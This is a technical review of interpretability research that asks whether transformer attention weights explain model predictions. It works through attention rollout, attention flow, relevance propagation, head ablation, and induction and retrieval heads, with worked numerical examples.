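Brunner and colleagues measured how much each input word contributes to each vector inside BERT. They computed the gradient of the vector with respect to every input word and expressed the size of each gradient as a share of the total. After the first layer, the original word at a position had a median share of 30.6% in that position's vector. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Their texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each word less than 2%. The original word usually remained the largest contributor, but another word contributed more at 30% of positions in the last two layers.

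The original word can still be recovered, though. The researchers trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to the input vectors, then chose the nearest word in the same text. This recovered 93% of the words. A late-layer vector at "waste" can therefore identify the word "waste" while depending mostly on the rest of the review. If a head in layer 10 puts a large weight on that position, it may be using the word, its context or both, and the weight doesn't show which.

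### Whether sparse attention helps

Some researchers have tried to make attention easier to interpret by making it sparse. Softmax gives every position some weight, but sparsemax can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. It chooses the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and are closest to the raw scores. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 in "the cat slept", softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. A heatmap with only a few non-zero cells seems to show which words mattered.

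Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on recurrent classifiers and small two-layer transformers. They compared attention weights with gradient importance, both for the input words and for the internal vectors that attention weighs. The table shows the mean Kendall's tau on the IMDb film reviews.

| Model | Attention and internal vectors | Attention and input words |
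|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors but worse with the importance of the words. Part of the improvement for internal vectors is automatic, since a vector with zero weight can't affect the weighted sum. The decline for words was less consistent on other datasets, and for recurrent networks reading short sentences from film reviews, agreement with the words rose from 0.25 to 0.45. The transformer results depend on using gradients to measure importance, because with leave-one-out the agreement was weak even for internal vectors (0.05 to 0.25).

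Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influence each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For the transformer on IMDb, the average was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a review of 179 words, 0.72 is equivalent to 42 words with equal influence, so a single non-zero weight can still fall on a vector that mixes dozens of words. They suspected that sparse attention encourages more mixing, but this measure was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of their six comparisons. Sparse attention seems to leave most of the mixing in place.

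### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing by combining the weights of all the layers. It first averages the heads in each layer, which gives one table of weights per layer. It then averages each table with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This represents the residual connection: if a layer adds the attention output AV to the existing vectors V, the result is (A + I)V, and halving A + I makes each row sum to 1 again. Finally, it multiplies the tables together, with the last layer on the left:

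$$R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1,\qquad \hat A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I)$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads the review "dull film", with these weights in its first and second layers:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of each table holds the weights for the query from "dull". In the last layer, these are 0.5 and 0.5, so a heatmap would show the two positions as equally important. Averaging with the identity and multiplying gives

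$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&0.375\\0.135&0.865\end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout therefore attributes 62.5% of the final vector at "dull" to the word "dull" and 37.5% to "film". The 62.5% is the sum of two routes. Information from "dull" can stay at its own position in both layers (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), or move to the position of "film" in the first layer and back in the second (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). With more layers there are many more routes, and the matrix product adds them all.

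### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe instead of a proportion. It asks how much could flow between the final vector and an input word if nothing else used the pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so one takes the minimum along each route where rollout would multiply:

$$\text{dull: }\min(0.75,0.8)+\min(0.25,0.1)=0.85$$

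$$\text{film: }\min(0.75,0.2)+\min(0.25,0.9)=0.45$$

These add up to 1.3 because the method calculates the flow for each word separately and can use the same pipe for both. They are therefore not shares of a total, but they can still be used to rank words. In deeper models, routes overlap and the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm, whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

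Flow usually gives more even scores than rollout, with similar values for a group of words. In one example, BERT had to fill in the hidden pronoun in "Mary convinced John of ___ love", and it gave "her" a higher probability than "his". Flow gave "Mary" the higher score, while rollout gave it to "John". Abnar and Zuidema describe only flow as consistent with the prediction, but this is a judgement about plausibility, since nobody had checked which name BERT relied on.

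### Agreement with erasure and gradients

For a more systematic test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, given the start of a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. They scored each word by how much the probability of the correct answer changed when they replaced the word with an "unknown" token, and separately by its gradient. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between these scores and the attention weights of the special token whose final vector the classifier reads.

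| Weights | Replacing the word | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, raw | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, all six layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| First layer, raw | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Rollout and flow agreed with both measures better than the last layer's raw weights did. But the raw weights of the first layer, where each position still corresponds to its own word, agreed almost as well as rollout over all six layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reading the last layer's weights as attention to the input words than for multiplying weights across layers.

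The correlations are also sensitive to the special token's weight on itself. At the first layer, rollout differs from the raw weights only in adding the identity matrix, which raises that weight and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. This change alone lowered the correlation with the replacement scores from 0.69 to 0.32. In such short texts, the results may depend heavily on where the special token falls in the ranking.

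On DistilBERT, with a sentiment task, correlations with gradients were low, at 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues found that other attribution methods also agree poorly with one another on this model, so these low correlations don't show which measure is wrong.

### The fixed residual share

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection each supply half of every new vector. In the "dull film" example, which word gets the larger weight depends on this assumption. Multiplying the raw tables, without the residual connection, gives 0.4 for "dull" and 0.6 for "film". If attention supplied only a fifth of each vector, "dull" would get 0.83.

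Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest that half is far too much for BERT. Rollout would take about 49% of each new vector from other positions, but they measured 18.8%. The difference compounds with depth, so after twelve layers the share that has stayed at its own position throughout would be about 0.03% under rollout's assumption and about 8% with the measured figure. The 8% is much closer to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found with gradients, although the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

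### Averaged heads and missing parts

Averaging the heads assumes that all of them matter equally. This assumption can fail badly, as when Cohen-Wang and colleagues found one informative head among many that favoured unrelated text. *EEGChaT* (2025), which describes a transformer for brain recordings, criticises averaging for the same reason and computes a separate rollout for each head. This method matches each head with the head of the same number in the next layer, which assumes that the two learn related things. But in an ordinary transformer the numbering is arbitrary, since swapping two heads in a layer along with their matrices leaves the output unchanged. Abnar and Zuidema avoid this problem by analysing one head at a time only in the layer of interest and averaging the heads in the layers below.

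Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it treats an attention sink as a major source of information even if the sink's value vector is tiny. In models that generate text, rollout favours the first token even without a sink. Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so whatever rollout traces to the first position stays there. Suppose a text has two words, and the second divides its attention equally between them in every layer. After the averaging, the second word keeps 0.75 of its share in each layer. After twelve layers, its share is 0.75¹², or about 3%, and rollout traces the other 97% to the first word. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only models whose tokens can attend to later ones, warned of this bias and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

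### When every position gets the same map

Multiplying many such tables also tends to make the rows of the product alike, because each table replaces the rows from the layers below with weighted averages of those rows. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) analyses this effect using the theory of Markov chains. The Dobrushin coefficient measures the largest difference between any two rows, from 0 if all rows are identical to 1 if some pair has no weight in common. In the "dull film" example, each layer's coefficient is 0.7 after averaging with the identity, and the product's is 0.49. With 24 layers like these, it would be about 0.0002, and the maps for "dull" and "film" would be practically the same.

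Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, reports a coefficient of only 0.0022 for the rollout of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision transformer, averaged over 512 images. (Averaging lowers the coefficient, so the rows for a single image may differ more.) If the model mixed its image patches in this way, their final vectors would be almost interchangeable. But other systems use these vectors to label individual pixels and estimate depth, which would be impossible if the patches had become indistinguishable. Rola concludes that whatever keeps the patches distinct must be in the parts that rollout leaves out: the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, normalisation, and residual connections with learned strengths.

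This is strong evidence that rollout can misdescribe how information moves through a deep model, but it doesn't rule out every use of the method. Biccari and colleagues applied it to transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, and treated it only as a description of how the attention tables combine. They also compared it with an approximation of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The two agreed on some of the top variables but only weakly over the full rankings.

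### One map for every possible answer

Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same map whichever output is being explained. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is the same as the map for "cat". Like raw weights, rollout can't separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it.

People still use rollout to measure what a model attends to. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for instance, describes training an image classifier to match human attention, and treats rollout as the model's attention. The paper uses rollout because the method includes every layer and the residual connections, which is a reasonable argument against using the last layer alone. But a closer match with human attention would then show that the combined weights have changed, without showing whether the classifier relies on different parts of the image.

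### Replacing weights with measured contributions

One family of successors keeps the multiplication but replaces the weights with better estimates of how much each position contributes. GlobEnc, from 2022, uses the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, including the residual connection and normalisation. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argue that length is not enough because it ignores direction. In their method, ALTI, a position contributes more the closer its vector is to the sum of all the contributions. Writing y for that sum, T_j for the vector from position j, and ‖·‖ for the sum of a vector's absolute values, the contribution is

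$$c_j=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y\|-\|y-T_j\|\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\ \|y\|-\|y-T_k\|\right)}$$

ALTI accounts for contributions that cancel out, which vector lengths do not. For the contributions (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (0, 1), ALTI gives shares of 0, 0 and 1. Its shares can still differ from the results of erasure, since removing only the first position would change the sum from (0, 1) to (−3, 1), even though that position's share is 0.

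Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa in two ways. They removed the top-ranked words and measured the drop in the predicted answer's probability, and they kept only those words and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. ALTI did better than the gradient methods on every model and dataset, slightly for short sentences and clearly for long reviews. It solves the problem of the fixed residual share by calculating the share from the vectors themselves, and it adds up the heads' actual outputs instead of averaging their weights. However, it leaves out the feed-forward networks and still gives the same map for every answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole layer, arguing that the components outside attention can considerably change how information mixes.

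### Starting from the answer

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, address the problem of getting the same map for every answer by working backwards from the answer being explained. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with that answer's score and divides it among the quantities that produced it, step by step, until it reaches the input. For example, if a number is the sum of 8 and 2 and has relevance 5, the 8 gets 4 and the 2 gets 1. The total relevance stays the same at each step.

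Residual connections cause trouble here because they add numbers that may have opposite signs. If 100 and −99 add up to 1, and the sum has relevance 1, the parts get relevances of 100 and −99. Over many layers, such numbers can grow out of control, so Chefer and colleagues rescale them at each residual connection and each matrix multiplication. They then build a table for each layer:

$$\bar A_l=I+\text{mean over heads of }\left(\nabla A_l\odot R_l\right)^{+}$$

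Here ∇A_l is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each attention weight, and R_l is the relevance that reached that weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. A head whose weights have no effect on the answer now adds almost nothing, and different answers produce different tables. The last step is to multiply the tables as in rollout.

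They tested the method on a vision transformer by masking pixels in order of relevance and averaging the model's accuracy as the masking progressed. They also checked how well each map matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

| Method | Accuracy, most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Match with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
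| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 78.3 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 |

The full method was best on all three measures, but its advantage over rollout was largest on the outlines. A classifier might recognise a ship partly from the sea around it, so matching the outline shows only that an explanation is plausible. Most of the improvement remains when the method uses only the last layer (third row). Chefer and colleagues attribute the advantage mostly to combining gradients with relevance, so multiplying across layers contributes fairly little.

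Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, explain why the multiplication may matter so little in a later and simpler version of the method. This version, called GAE, uses the attention weights themselves in place of the relevance R_l. For two layers, with B₁ and B₂ as the gradient-weighted tables, the product is

$$(I+B_2)(I+B_1)=I+B_1+B_2+B_2B_1$$

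On 5,000 ImageNet images, the entries of these tables averaged about 0.00002, so their products were negligible. GAE is therefore almost the same as adding up the layers, and a plain sum gave nearly identical results in a masking test.

Cui and Fan also object that each entry of B already represents a contribution to the output. If the output is a length in metres, B₁ is in metres and B₂B₁ is in square metres, so adding them makes no sense. When they made all the inputs to a small linear model 10,000 times larger, every contribution to the output grew by the same factor, so the relative importance of the two image patches should have stayed the same. Instead, the ratio between the patches' GAE scores rose from about 1.06 to 1.79. This problem hasn't shown up in practice because the entries of B are usually tiny, but it means that GAE's success is poor evidence that weights can be traced through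 the layers by multiplication.

Another problem is that these methods discard negative values. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries weighting the attention by the full gradient or by its absolute value instead.

### Where relevance propagation departs from leave-one-out

More recent forms of LRP pass relevance through the model's actual operations all the way to the input, and no longer multiply tables. The difficult step is attention, which multiplies weights by values. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the weights as fixed numbers and passes all the relevance to the values. Achtibat and colleagues, who introduced AttnLRP in 2024, objected that this ignores how the model computed its weights. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. It passes the weights' half back through softmax, using a linear approximation, and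 then divides it equally between the queries and keys.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved that this equal division can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first, or the last two:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Relevance of x₃ |
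|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first network, x₃ gets half of 24, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second, x₁ gets the larger part. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

To check this in trained models, they built two attention networks without softmax, which classified small images of handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. Without softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) give the same output. The two networks shared all their parameters and differed only in the order of multiplication, yet the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79 instead of 1. The correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

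An ordinary transformer can't rearrange the calculation this way, because softmax comes between the two multiplications. The proof therefore shows that AttnLRP's rule is partly arbitrary, but not how much this affects BERT or a language model. You and colleagues acknowledge that softmax prevents a direct test. They suspect that softmax is also a second source of error, since a linear approximation describes small changes in the scores, whereas leaving out a word causes a large one.

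They tested this second idea on BERT by comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which avoids softmax altogether. The table also gives the result of a test in which they removed words one after another. The result is how much lower the model's output was, on average, when they removed the highest-ranked words first than when they removed the lowest-ranked first.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDb | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDb |
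|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short sentences of SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. When the researchers treated the weights as fixed in only some layers, agreement improved most when those were the middle and later layers. But on whole film reviews, there was almost no difference between the two methods.

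A method can also disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong. On the film reviews, both forms of LRP did about twice as well as leave-one-out in the removal test, probably because LRP can give credit to redundant words, such as "awful" and "dreadful", that leave-one-out misses. The results are therefore evidence that AttnLRP approximates leave-one-out poorly, but only weak evidence that it explains BERT poorly.

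Rollout did badly on both measures. The methods that did well also use the attention weights, but combine them with the values, the later layers and the score for a particular answer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) similarly reports that AttnLRP was the most faithful method on every model tested, in this case transformers that read gene activity in cells. In one of those models, replacing AttnLRP with a rule that treats the attention weights as fixed, as CP-LRP does, barely changed the ranking of genes.

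## What do experiments that disable attention show about what a model uses?

Rollout and relevance propagation use an unaltered run of the model. A more direct test is to alter the attention and see whether the output changes. If a head's weights suggest that it copies names from earlier in the text, disabling the head should make the model worse at producing those names.

### Ways of disabling attention

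Researchers use four main interventions. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write this by giving each head a switch ξ:

$$\text{output of the attention step}=\sum_h\xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$$

Each attention head has a switch that is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. Some of the resulting damage may occur only because the model receives unfamiliar input, as it does when a word is deleted from a text. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts.

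Blocking, also called attention knockout, stops one position from using information from another. It sets the score between them to minus infinity before softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. Patching runs the model on two texts and copies a head's output from one run into the other.

The table shows what each intervention does to the head from "the cat slept", where the values were (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "slept" and (1, 1) for "the". We assume that the head's average output is (0.4, 0.6) and that "dog" has the same key as "cat" but the value (−1, 0).

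| Intervention | Head's output at "slept" |
|---|---|
| None | (0.755, 0.335) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Blocking "cat" | (0.269, 1.000) |
| Patching from "the dog slept" | (−0.575, 0.335) |

Zero and mean ablation remove everything the head does, so they test whether the model uses the head, not whether it matters where the head's weights fall. Blocking comes closer to testing a heatmap, because it changes only where the head gets its information. But, as with deleting an attention sink, the weight moves to the other words, so a change in the model's answer could come from losing "cat" or from the extra weight on "slept" and "the". *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged and zeroing the head's output after the weighted sum.

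### The early pruning results

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French transformer and measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Of the 96 self-attention heads that process the source sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and for 4 of those the score rose. They also took a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and reduced one layer at a time to its best single head. Performance did not drop significantly for any of the 12 layers. But the translation model lost 13.56 of its 36.05 BLEU points when its last layer kept only one head for attending from the translation to the source sentence.

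Removing heads from across the whole model had little effect on performance until about 20% of a translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone, after which performance fell sharply. Most heads are dispensable individually, but both models needed a majority of their heads to maintain performance.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed most of the encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training the model with a penalty for every open gate. Closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

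Before any heads were removed, they were sorted by their weights. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, syntactic heads followed a grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer favoured the rarest words in the sentence. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed, so in this model the weights were a reasonable guide to which heads mattered. However, the encoder kept learning as heads were removed, and some functions moved to the heads that remained. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a translation model can manage with after adjusting, which may be far fewer than it was using before.

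Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review of head ablation misreports several of these results. It says Michel and colleagues could remove 70 to 90% of BERT's heads, but the correct figure is 40%. It lists positional heads among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, which found the opposite. It also says that Serrano and Smith compared ablation with attention rollout on BERT's heads in 2019, but rollout did not appear until 2020, and Serrano and Smith did not study BERT. Its general conclusion, that models have both specialised and redundant heads, is still sound.

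### Induction heads

A better test of the weights is to use them to predict which abilities a model will lose if particular heads are disabled, then disable those heads and check. The best-known case is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again. At the second "Ada", an induction head puts most of its attention weight on "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to predict that word next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

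The pattern takes two heads. One in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "Lovelace" also contains the information that "Ada" came just before it. The induction head's query from the second "Ada" then matches that information. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't do this, but when Olsson and colleagues changed the keys to mix each token with the one before it, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text.

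Olsson and colleagues measured a model's ability to learn from context by how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this improvement disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They did not run this experiment on their largest models.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3 8B by how much weight each put on the induction position in random sequences. They then either used mean ablation on the top 1% or 3% of heads, or only blocked those heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. In each task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to classify another, for instance by telling "X H X H" from four random letters. The table shows accuracy with 3% of the heads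 disabled. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Intact model | Induction heads ablated | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Pairs of word categories | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Ablating only the top 1%, about ten heads, was enough to lower accuracy on the repetition task to 59.7%.

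This is strong evidence that a weight pattern can identify something the model uses. The researchers chose the heads using meaningless text, and on the letter tasks, blocking the pattern caused most of the damage that removing the heads caused. On the word pairs, blocking it caused only a little over half of that damage, so those heads must also have contributed in some other way.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task that the examples in the prompt define. They found these heads by patching. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer defined the task. Then they inserted a head's average output from unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

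In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2% on both induction and function vector scores. But the two scores were correlated, so ablating the top induction heads also tended to remove some heads that carried task information. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were ablated. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models.

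A head with a clear induction pattern can therefore be important for a reason that its weights don't show. This doesn't overturn Crosbie and Shutova's result, since the tasks were different and matching letter patterns may well need induction. The objection also applies less to their blocking experiment than to their ablations, although a function vector head might collect its information through the blocked weights too.

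Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained 180 small transformers that could follow either a hierarchical rule or a simpler linear one, then made all their attention weights uniform. Models whose heads detected violations of the hierarchy followed the linear rule more afterward, as one might expect, but those whose heads matched signs across the hierarchy followed the hierarchical rule more.

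### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used attention weights to find the heads that fetch facts from long documents. They took a long text and inserted an unrelated sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head scored a hit when the model produced a token from the hidden sentence while the head's largest weight was on that token. The head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence's tokens that it hit. In every model they tested, only about 3 to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1.

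Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on this test to below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less harm. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently but made up an answer, such as "go to the beach". Disabling the heads hardly affected Mistral 7B when it answered questions directly from what it had learned in training, but it hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, which requires looking back at the question. General damage to the model would have affected both kinds of answer.

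The set of retrieval heads changes from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same criterion at each step in Llama 3.1 8B. An average of 13 heads met it at a given step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. For each token, they ran the model normally, noted which heads were pointing at the right token, and repeated the step with those heads disabled. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list of the best retrievers. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they were disabling 20 heads chosen this way.

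The weights at a particular step were therefore a better guide than a head's average behaviour. But copying is an unusually easy case for interpreting weights, because the answer appears word for word in the text. If a model paraphrases a passage or combines two facts, there may be no single token that the weights should fall on. These experiments also disabled whole heads, so they show that heads with this pattern matter, but they don't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of everything else the heads do.

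### Redundancy and compensation

Removing a head may have little effect even if the model uses it, because other heads may do the same job. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating one induction head in Llama 3.1 8B barely affected the model's ability to recognise patterns, but ablating more than three effectively disabled that ability. Someone who ablated these heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered. Some of the heads that Michel and colleagues found dispensable may have been redundant in this way.

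Normalisation makes the problem worse, as Olsson and colleagues point out. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the first entry of a vector, and the second entry is 1. The model then rescales the vector to length 1:

$$\frac{(6,1)}{\sqrt{37}}=(0.986,\,0.164),\qquad\frac{(3,1)}{\sqrt{10}}=(0.949,\,0.316)$$

Removing one head halves the first entry before rescaling but lowers it by only 4% afterwards. Removing both takes it to zero.

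Compensation is different from redundancy, because the backup starts working only after the damage. When Lin and colleagues disabled the heads that were pointing at the hidden sentence, other heads started pointing at it. These included several of the best retrievers on the fixed list, though not enough to save the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda showing that later parts of a model partly compensate for an ablated head, by amounts that vary with the input. The paper compares this to experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of a finch's brain stops it from singing properly at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. Ablation therefore measures how the whole system responds to losing a part, and not simply what the part was doing. (Kadem and Zheng credit Voita and colleagues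 with the discovery of backup heads, but in that study functions moved between heads during further training.)

If removing a single head has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model wasn't using it. A large effect is more informative, especially if it is limited to the predicted ability and doesn't appear when researchers remove random heads. Even then, it shows only that the head matters. Accuracy could fall by the same amount after removing a head that copies a word, one that identifies the task, or one that helps a later head find the right position. To tell these apart, researchers have to work out how the predictions of each explanation differ and test them, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

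### The objection that nobody can intervene on attention alone

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue that manipulating attention can't support causal explanations. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must describe what would have happened if things had been different. The evidence for it must come from surgical interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant.

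Grimsley and colleagues apply this standard to the experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith. Those researchers changed the weights but not the earlier calculations that produce them, so Grimsley and colleagues deny that the interventions were surgical. They see no way to meet the requirement in a model with millions of interdependent parameters, and they conclude that attention is not explanation "by definition". They recommend non-causal explanations instead. For example, mathematicians use the layout of Königsberg's bridges, rather than causes and effects, to explain why nobody can cross each bridge exactly once. *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes that the conclusion about attention holds only under a causal definition of explanation.

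The requirement seems too strict, though. Grimsley and colleagues say that a surgical intervention is impossible when one variable affects another only through intermediate steps, because holding those steps constant would prevent any effect. By that standard, flipping a switch couldn't explain why a lamp came on, since the current in the wire changes too. To learn whether the switch matters, one has to hold the lamp's other causes constant and let the current change with the switch.

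Researchers can intervene on a transformer more precisely than on almost any other system. Within a single pass through the layers, changing a head in layer 10 doesn't affect layers 1 to 9 or the other heads in layer 10. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies patching to models that read medical images, describes this in the language of causal models. Fixing a head's output at its value from another run cuts it off from its usual causes, while everything after it follows the same equations as before.

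*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested a still narrower change, using questions about images that some models answered correctly only after a series of internal visual steps. The researchers removed those steps and changed only how the attention weight was distributed over the image, keeping its total constant. This recovered some of the lost answers, so the distribution of the weights had a causal effect. But even an "oracle" distribution recovered only 49 to 60% of them, so attention was only part of the explanation.

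These replies answer only part of the objection. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, setting weights by hand doesn't show what would happen if the network had arrived at different weights by itself. The weights also apply to vectors that already mix information from several words, so finding out which words were responsible for the output requires changing the words rather than the weights.

### Checking weights against interventions

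Some recent methods treat attention weights as evidence whose reliability has to be measured. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, compute scores from attention weights using a learned coefficient for each head. They block attention to parts of a text in every layer and head, and learn which weights predict the effects. They also tested the scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require two passages hidden among several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest scores improved the model's answers, and helped more than selecting passages by average attention or by a method that tests 32 random removals for every question. This improvement doesn't prove that the model had used those passages, because a passage can be useful for answering a question even if the model had ignored it.

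Other researchers have put attention weights inside the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the total when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join. SHAP treats the inputs as players and the model's prediction as the total. An attention-based version computes the total from the weights instead. In the simplest case, the total for a group of words is the sum of all the weights among them, and word i's share works out as

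$$\phi_i=\alpha_{ii}+\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}(\alpha_{ij}+\alpha_{ji})$$

For the first-layer weights in the "dull film" example, "dull" gets 0.6 + (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.9 and "film" gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The shares add up to 2, the total attention weight of the two queries, but they don't show how much each word contributed to the model's verdict. The calculation leaves out the value vectors and later layers, so the mathematical appeal of the Shapley value doesn't make the scores faithful. They need the same checks as the raw weights.

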